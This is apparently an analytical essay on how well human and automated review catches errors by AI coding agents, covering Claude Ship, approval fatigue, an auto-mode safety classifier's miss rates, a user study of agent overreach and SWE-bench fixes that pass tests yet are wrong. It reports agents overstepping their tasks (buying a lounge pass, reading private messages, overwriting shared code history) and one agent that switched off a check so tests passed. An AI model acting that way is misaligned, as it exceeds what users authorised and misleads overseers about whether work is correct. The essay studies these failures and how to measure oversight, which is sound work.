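The team also loses a way to spread understanding of the code among colleagues, which Wang acknowledges is a second purpose of code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skills, that could make it harder for a person to step in when the automated checks fail. InfoQ also highlights a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which suggests that someone needs to decide when an automated reviewer should stop.

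### Claude Ship

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a set of review agents to customers in beta. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) gives waiting for review as the reason: developers open a pull request, start something else, and then have to return to old code when the review arrives. The first agent, Code Review, looks for faults and tries to disprove its own findings before posting them. PR Steward repairs failed tests, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to comments. It explains after each update how to undo it, and Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides whether a change may go ahead under rules the customer has written.

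Those rules sit in a file in the customer's repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, they can set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. When several rules apply, the strictest one counts. A shop could let Claude approve corrections to its help pages and still require two people to approve changes to the code that sends refunds. The help pages would then get only a post-hoc audit, while the refund code would also get human review.

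Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's own uses. Documentation had misled a customer about which access key could retrieve certain usage data. A product manager asked an agent whether a fix was under way, and the agent opened a pull request with the correction. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the change was merged that evening.

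Anthropic warns that the system may miss bugs and security flaws, and it advises most customers to start in observe-only mode before making merges depend on Claude's approval. During that period, a team can compare Claude's decisions with its own reviewers' decisions. It could also plant known faults in its code and measure what share Claude misses.

Anthropic's published figures suggest that the comments from its Code Review tool are worth reading, but they don't measure how many faults the tool missed. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that substantive comments appeared on 16% of Anthropic's pull requests before it adopted the tool and on 54% afterwards, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

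Another objection is that Claude is reviewing code it wrote. Yin argues that a second language model is not an independent check, because it may make the same kinds of mistake as the first. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) searched their own logs for changes that Claude had passed and a different model had then reviewed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 cases. These records come from one developer and don't include what a second review by Claude would have found, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code twice. A team could test this by having Claude and a different model each do a second review of the same changes. Tests that execute the code are a more independent check than either model, provided the agent didn't decide what they test.

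## The case for accepting output unchecked

Checking uses resources on every run but helps only when it catches an error. If errors are rare, minor or easy to undo, an organisation can spend more on checking than it would have lost by accepting everything. Supporters of unchecked acceptance start from this comparison, which can be written as a short formula.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the error rate, *m* the check's miss rate, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking one run. A run contains an error with probability *p*, the check catches that error with probability 1 − *m*, and catching it saves *L*. The check therefore pays only if

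*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose an AI agent gets 2% of a shop's refunds wrong, and a clerk who never misses an error spends $5 worth of time checking each refund. If an error costs the shop $100, the check saves an average of $2 per refund, which is less than it costs, so the shop should skip it. If an error costs $1,000, the check saves an average of $20 and the shop should make it. The break-even loss per error is $250, or $500 if the clerk misses half the errors.

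False alarms add to *c*. If the clerk who never misses an error also queries 10% of the correct refunds, and each query costs $10 to resolve, the check costs another 98 cents per run and the break-even loss rises to $299.

The rule compares a particular check with no check. An automated test that costs five cents and catches half the errors pays for itself once an error costs more than $5. Someone who shows that a human reviewer is too expensive still has to show the same for every cheaper check to justify accepting output unchecked.

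### Inputs that are hard to estimate

The cost of a check is usually the easiest input to find, because a manager can time the reviewer or read the bill. The other three are rarely known. An organisation that checks nothing tends to underestimate *p*, because it counts only the errors it happens to discover. Measuring *m* requires planting errors or having a second person read the same runs.

A period of checking can justify accepting later output unchecked. About 300 checked runs without an error put the error rate below roughly 1%. At that rate, a $5 check isn't worth paying for unless an error costs more than $500, at least until the model or the task changes.

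The average loss per error is even harder to estimate, because a few very expensive errors can make up most of it. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the last one costs $50,000. The average loss is then $599, so the clerk's check is worth making, but a shop that judged by the typical $100 error would skip it. The shop may not discover its mistake soon. At a 2% error rate, it would need about 2,500 runs to see 50 errors, and there is a 60% chance that none of those 50 would be the expensive kind.

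An average also doesn't distinguish a loss the shop can absorb from one that would close it. A shop that could not survive losing $50,000 has reason to check even when, by the formula, checking costs more than the average loss it prevents. The person who skips the check also may not bear the loss. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop's accounts may show no loss.

### Cheap work, visible errors and strong models

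For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work they could verify quickly and work whose quality mattered little, such as throwaway debugging code. They estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including small, nice-to-have tools and dashboards. If such a tool isn't worth the effort of a careful check, it realistically won't be built unless people accept it unchecked.

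Still, more than half of these engineers said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and some may have counted work they checked lightly. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and later models are more capable, so the share may well be higher now.

Reversible work is another candidate for unchecked acceptance. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so an agent that answers customers may take many while one that edits code takes almost none. Even when an error is reversible, someone has to notice it before it can be undone.

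Some errors are hard to miss once people use the output. If a login fix locks out every customer, they will complain within minutes and the engineer can restore the old version. But customers won't complain about a fix that still accepts an empty password, because they can log in as usual. A user who relies on noticing errors in use should therefore consider which kinds would go unnoticed.

A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent works, reduces *L* without anyone reviewing the run. If the agent deletes every file in a disposable copy, the owner loses only the time it takes to make another. Most of the effort goes into the initial set-up rather than each run. The protection ends when someone uses the output outside the sandbox.

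Reviewers can also catch fewer errors as models improve, because *p* falls and, if the remaining errors are subtler, *m* rises. If *p* drops from 2% to 0.5% while the clerk's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the break-even loss for the same $5 check increases from about $310 to $2,500.

Some of Anthropic's internal data fit this argument. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and the trend doesn't show that the remaining interventions were useless.

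A larger set of usage data suggests that users who know the subject still get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had reached their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions by apparent novices met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

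Those users both directed the agent and checked its work, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. On average, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts may therefore do better mostly because they set the task well, in which case reading every edit afterwards would help less than the success rates suggest.

### Deciding not to check, and never deciding

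Acceptance is deliberate when someone has considered how often the agent fails and how much harm a failure would do, and has decided that a check isn't worth making. It happens by default when nobody makes that decision. A reviewer may fall behind, start skimming and eventually stop, or a team may adopt an agent without asking who will read its work.

Whether or not a team has a reason for skipping the check, the output goes through, and the formula may even support skipping it in both cases. But a stated reason gives the team something to revisit when the work changes. If it let an agent correct help pages unchecked because mistakes there do little harm, it has grounds to think again before letting the agent edit the refund code.

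The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developers and need not increase automatically as the agent becomes more capable.

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such models, 11% said they never verify the output, 51% said they verify it selectively and 38% said they always verify it.

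Some of the selective checkers use reasoning much like the break-even rule. One participant trusts an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but verifies information for a university essay. Another is more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they know too little to judge the answer themselves, and when it seems illogical. The potential harm relates to *L*, and the other two considerations relate to the chance that the answer contains an error they would miss.

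Only 3% of participants explicitly justified not verifying the output. Ryser and colleagues attribute most of the unchecked use to missing knowledge. One person, for example, thought that ChatGPT was reputable.

The survey, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, covered a chatbot's answers, so it can't show how people treat an agent's actions. Respondents may also have overstated how carefully they check, since some who said they always verify also admitted relying uncritically on summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That is close to the 62% in their own survey who skip at least some checks.

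### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured what people do with an agent instead of asking them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. The default settings at the time required approval for each action, so these users' acceptance was deliberate at least in the sense that they had chosen to change the settings.

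Experience may not account for the whole difference. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Users have also reported damage under automatic approval, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

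The experienced users kept supervising. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that new users who approve each action beforehand have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more input.

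The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. But a typical session has about four turns, according to the later study of expertise, so interrupting 9% of turns would mean interrupting about 31% of sessions at least once, if the interruptions were independent. Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

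People supervise AI agents less on more complex tasks. Among customers' tool calls through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

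The agent can make up for some of this by asking for clarification. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in less friction. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, where people can run the result and see whether it works. It acknowledges that the shift from approving each action to monitoring may be slower in fields such as law or medicine, where checking the output can take considerable effort.

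### Pull requests without a reviewer's comment

Automatic approval applies to an agent's actions during a run. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examines the finished code. It counts pull requests in open-source projects that closed without a comment or review from anyone except the author and automated tools. It compares three groups of pull requests from the same projects and period: those written by people alone, those written by people with an AI agent, and those submitted by an account that looked like a bot.

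| Who made the pull request | Merged without outside comment or review | Closed unmerged without outside comment or review |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| A person with an AI agent | 79.0% | 59.9% |
| A bot account | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Newcomers' work received even less review when they used an agent. Among contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, about 87% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside comment or review. They took an average of 0.18 days (a little over four hours) to merge. Newcomers who worked without AI waited 3.68 days and received more reviews than established contributors did.

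A lack of comments is only weak evidence that nobody checked a change. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, and the author may have checked the agent's work before submitting it. Gao and colleagues did not analyse the causes, but they suspect that many AI-assisted changes were easy. Some apparent newcomers may also have been established contributors using a second username.

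The same caution applies to the low figures for bot accounts. When a person tells an agent to open a pull request under the agent's own account, that person's comments count as outside feedback. If the person submits the same change under their own name, their comments don't count because they are the author. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect whose account opened the pull request.

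Gao and colleagues also looked for written rules on AI agents. They examined files from 145 repositories that matched a keyword search for terms such as "agent" and found guidance in only 19. The lack of written guidance looks more like acceptance by default than a considered decision to stop reviewing, though a project can have a sensible policy without writing it down.

### Statements from AI laboratories

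*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes several people who build AI models and no longer read much of the code those models write. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He presented this as a problem, saying that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work driven by models.

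A colleague who goes by roon wrote on X in 2026 that staff had "really no choice" but to have a second copy of OpenAI's Astra model read or use the first copy's output. Roon estimated that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a more deliberate change in *Steps of AI Adoption*, which he posted on X on 16 July 2026. He placed Anthropic at the third step and "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at the third step deal only with exceptions and rely on automated reviews and controls on what goes into the agents as safeguards. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

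In January, InfoQ (2026) reported that Cherny's workflow let his team concentrate on code review and steering, and that the code was already in good shape when an engineer read the pull request. Cherny's July post was about the whole company rather than his team, so comparing the two accounts doesn't clearly show what changed between them.

The amount of work agents do helps explain the change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to read, but a researcher with a full day's work of their own could hardly also follow three workdays of agent activity.

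None of these statements describes code that goes entirely unchecked. Cherny's third step includes automated reviews, and roon's second model may catch errors if it reads the first model's output critically, but not if it only builds on that output. The statements also come from three people who chose to speak publicly. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide for customers to software development with agents, is more conservative and recommends rebuilding the process around AI while keeping humans in the loop.

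The arguments from reversibility and visible errors also apply poorly to research on new models. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in AI-written research code can carry over into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and can be fixed only by retraining. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people could not, any release that depended on the work would be delayed.

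## Whether human reviewers still catch errors as volume grows

As the volume of work grows, human review can weaken in two ways. Reviewers may read a smaller share of the work, which lowers coverage, or they may read each item less carefully, which raises the miss rate. Coverage is fairly easy to measure, because most software records who approved what. The miss rate is harder to measure, because people rarely know which items were faulty outside an experiment.

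*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with that better performer, pairs tended to do worse on decisions and better when the person was the stronger of the two. These results give reason to doubt that adding a person always improves a decision, but the experiments predate today's agents and can't show how people cope with a long run of an agent's requests.

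### Approving eighteen actions in a row

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, in which it tidied the inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished planning a trip. Eleven actions were part of the task, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

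Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, a Claude model had already judged each action, letting eight through and passing ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. In the third, participants wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Any action under "ask" came to them as a request.

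| Design | People | Requests per person | Overreach that went through | Average time on decisions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60.4% | 129 seconds |

The people who decided on every action had 100% coverage and a 40% miss rate. They also allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they weren't simply refusing a lot of actions.

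After adjusting for the action and the order, Yan estimates that the own-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

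The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then often said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

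Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted everything outside the assigned task as overreach, though a participant may have welcomed the extra help. Of the 34 people who saw every request, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, their miss rate falls from 40% to 32%. But people also sometimes approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to handle similar cases. People in the own-rules group approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched a case to which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may not have read them.

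Yan recruited US residents through the testing platform UserTesting over two days in August 2026 and paid them $10 each. At first the software assigned people to the three designs at random. Later recruits all went into the own-rules group to bring its size closer to the others, so the final comparison wasn't fully randomised. When Yan left these recruits out, the gaps grew to 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5), so the late recruitment doesn't explain the result, though only 16 people remained in the own-rules group.

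A more serious limit is that the study was a simulation. Participants may have taken less care than they would with their own bank account, because no real money or messages were at stake, or more care, because Yan had told them that their job was to supervise the assistant. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, which is probably far more than people encounter in ordinary use.

The experiment also provides little evidence about volume, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. But it suggests that people miss a good deal even before much fatigue builds up. The model-review group had to answer 10 requests instead of 18 and still let through at least as much overreach. Participants still reported a strong sense of control under all three designs.

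### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests, and warns that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. Fatigue may well set in, but a high acceptance rate doesn't prove it, since the rate also depends on how many requests deserve a refusal.

Let *b* be the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, here the share of good requests that the user refuses. The acceptance rate is then

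(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b* × *m*.

A 93% approval rate can mean that the user catches all of the bad requests, half of them or none. The rate is 93% if 7% of requests are bad and the user refuses exactly those, or if 14% are bad and the user refuses only half of them. It is also about 93% if 1% are bad and the user approves all of those but refuses about 7% of the good requests for no reason.

Yan's results give a more realistic example. Participants who decided on every action accepted 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach. Suppose the same people faced a stream of requests in which only 2% were overreach. They would accept

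0.98 × 0.941 + 0.02 × 0.403 = 0.930,

or 93%, while still stopping about 60% of the overreach. A person who clicks "yes" without reading would accept 100%.

Better evidence of inattention would be a user who accepts more and more requests of the same kind as a session goes on, or who decides faster than anyone could read. A study by Yu and colleagues, cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this. It found that individual reviewers of agents' pull requests approved more and commented less over time. But the reviewers might have approved more because the agents had improved, or because they had learned where the faults usually are.

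Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, first allows or flags each action. If it flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence its decision.

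Anthropic tested the two-stage system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The fast stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52, but it would have blocked 8.5% of benign actions. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the system would block far fewer benign actions.

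The 17% is a rough figure because it amounts to about nine actions in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Because human refusals helped to select them, a human reviewer's score on the same set would look better than it should. Comparing the 17% with the 40% in Yan's experiment would be just as misleading, because both the actions and the people were different.

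In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", and the agent then overwrites the code's shared history. The instruction doesn't clearly authorise that action, and the user is best placed to say whether they meant it.

Anthropic describes the classifier as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission requests, and as arguably a step backwards for people who read each one carefully. An acceptance rate of 93% isn't enough to work out how many users are in each group. The tested version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken it, so a current classifier may miss less.

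### When asking more often is less safe

If reviewers' attention fades as requests repeat, an agent that asks more often could end up doing more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A program gives each proposed action a risk score, runs the actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. After *n* reviews, the chance is

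*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches 70% of dangerous actions by the 40th review, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

In this model, every request makes the review of later ones less reliable. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity, the catch rate is still well above its floor, and 20 dangerous actions are yet to come. One more request lowers the chance of catching each of them by 0.02, which adds 0.4 expected misses. If the action in that request has a 10% chance of being dangerous, reviewing it can prevent at most 0.1 expected misses, so the request does more harm than good.

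Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sent 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

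This result comes from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. A reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing every action. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break. The perfect start looks too generous, since Yan's participants missed 40% of the overreach within 18 requests. A reviewer who can rest between requests might perform better than the simulated one.

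Turan presents the work as a reason to study real reviewers. Based on the model, such a study should measure how fast the miss rate rises with each request and how much a break helps. The study would also have to settle which actions count as dangerous. Turan was the only person to label the 125 actions. When a language model labelled them while playing three different reviewers, from cautious to pragmatic, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

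### A company that doubled its output

Reviews of finished code leave a fuller record than clicks on permission requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to merge twice as many pull requests per person within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

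The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

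People still reviewed more code than before because the total grew so much. If these shares started from the same period as the volume figure, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. There seems to be a limit to how much careful review a person can do, and pull requests beyond that limit seem to get a quick approval or no human review.

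A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, here or in the open-source projects that merged changes without comment. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was in place, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Review thinned for both kinds of pull request, though by the end about 90% of pull requests were AI-written.

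If reviewers had been catching many faults, one would expect more to get through once they reviewed less. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly across the company and didn't rise among developers who took up AI tools. Within a week of merging AI-written code, authors were somewhat more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository. But they were also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a new feature, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than more repairs in particular.

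This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts, here as in the Claude Code team's figures, leave out faults that nobody noticed or that someone repaired with a new change. With fewer people reading the code, more faults may go unnoticed. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

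AI review spread through the company at the same time as human review declined, so even a perfect count of faults would not establish the cause. People may have caught few faults before, or AI reviewers may now catch the ones people used to. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new repositories, so results might differ at a firm with older code.

### Two pictures of open-source projects

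Bodkin and colleagues looked for similar strain in open-source projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared merged pull requests from early 2024, before they could detect any use of agents, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code.

The share of pull requests that people reviewed held up fairly well. It was about 80% for those that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. The exception was 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The review rate for their pull requests fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout.

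The number of comments per line fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. The figure was 46% for code with no trace of AI, though this group surely includes AI-written code that the analysis couldn't detect. Bodkin and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign of reduced attention, but the rate would also fall to about 35% if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. So these reviewers may have been working as hard as ever, much like those at He and colleagues' company, even though they discussed each line far less.

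Agarwal and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the company study, found the opposite trend in public repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for pull requests written by humans.

Agarwal and colleagues warn against relying on the direction of such trends, because a reasonable change in method can reverse it. For example, a developer might ask an agent for a login fix, read the result and merge it. A researcher could count this as a review of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who had examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if these checks count as independent, and less if they don't. Reviewing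 practices may also differ between a company with a target to meet and a volunteer project without one.

### What developers say about their own reviews

A survey of 377 people in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that reviewers still look at most AI-written code but don't fully understand it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). In the survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but the sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain if companies think their reviewers can't keep up.

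Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% thought reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change could affect the rest of the system. A reviewer who knows only the purpose of the login fix could confirm that it handles empty passwords, but would probably miss that it also logs out every current user.

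The 82% is self-reported, and people may well remember doing more reviewing than they did. The survey's most useful finding is that only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said it tracks nothing about code review. A company that doesn't record which defects its reviewers missed can't tell whether they are missing more than they used to.

### Examining the people instead of the code

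Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a response to less thorough review. In these audits, designed for laboratories that build the most capable AI models, people explain AI-written work to independent auditors. Each audit resembles an oral exam, lasts up to about ninety minutes, and takes place at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. An AI assistant may find and display parts of the work but may not supply the answers.

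The auditors expect a thorough grasp of the design, the code and the process behind it, and good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't. At least one person has to be able to answer questions about every important aspect. A single failure delays the releases that depend on the work, and after repeated failures the organisation would also have to withdraw earlier releases.

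Like other audits, these rely on sampling. If people don't adequately understand one piece of work in four, auditing 17 pieces chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is one in twenty, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to read more carefully when they know someone may question them. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation.

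The method still needs a trial. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, the method suits a few important pieces of work, not a daily flow of pull requests. It also measures understanding, which helps people find errors but doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, an engineer could explain every line of the login fix without having thought to try a single space.

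### Comparing work with and without review

A company could measure what human reviewers still catch by running every low-risk change through the same tests and AI review, then sending a random half to a person as well. Any difference in later faults between the two halves would be due to the human review. Records from the company in He and colleagues' study can't isolate that effect because AI review arrived there as human review declined.

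The company would have to count more than reverts. It could trace incidents and bug fixes back to the changes that caused them. Months later, it could also have engineers inspect a sample from each half without knowing which changes a person had reviewed. If 2% of changes cause a fault without human review and a reviewer prevents half of these faults, about 2,300 changes in each half give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could gather that many in a few weeks. For faults that occur in only one change in a thousand, it would need about 47,000 changes in each half, which would take more than a year to gather.

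The company could also randomly assign some reviewers five changes a day and others twenty. If the reviewers with twenty prevented fewer faults per change, that would be direct evidence that volume weakens review, and it would show roughly where to set the limit.

Few companies would agree to skip human review for code that moves money, and results from low-risk changes may not apply to it. For that code and for permission requests, companies could instead test reviewers by planting known errors. For example, an agent working in a sandbox could ask for something plainly outside its task at the tenth request and again at the two-hundredth. The share of people who refuse at each point would replace the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume.

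## Whether an audit can tell a good run from a bad one

An audit can pass a faulty run or flag a sound one. The best evidence on both mistakes comes from software benchmarks, where automated tests have graded thousands of agent runs and researchers have since checked the grades. They have studied SWE-bench most closely. It gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project and grades the agent's fix with tests the agent never sees. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for unfair tests.

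### Wrong fixes that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined fixes from three coding agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files the original developers had changed when they repaired each bug. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed.

They then looked for errors that no existing test covered. A language model wrote new tests meant to pass on only one of the two fixes, the developers' or the agent's. Of the agents' fixes that had passed the existing tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' version. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these fixes by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing fixes were wrong, which had raised the agents' reported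 success rates by a little over six percentage points.

In one task, a geometry program wrongly reported that coordinates were imaginary. The agent fixed this by switching off the check in the mode where the false report appeared. The report went away and the tests passed, but the program would now accept imaginary coordinates in that mode.

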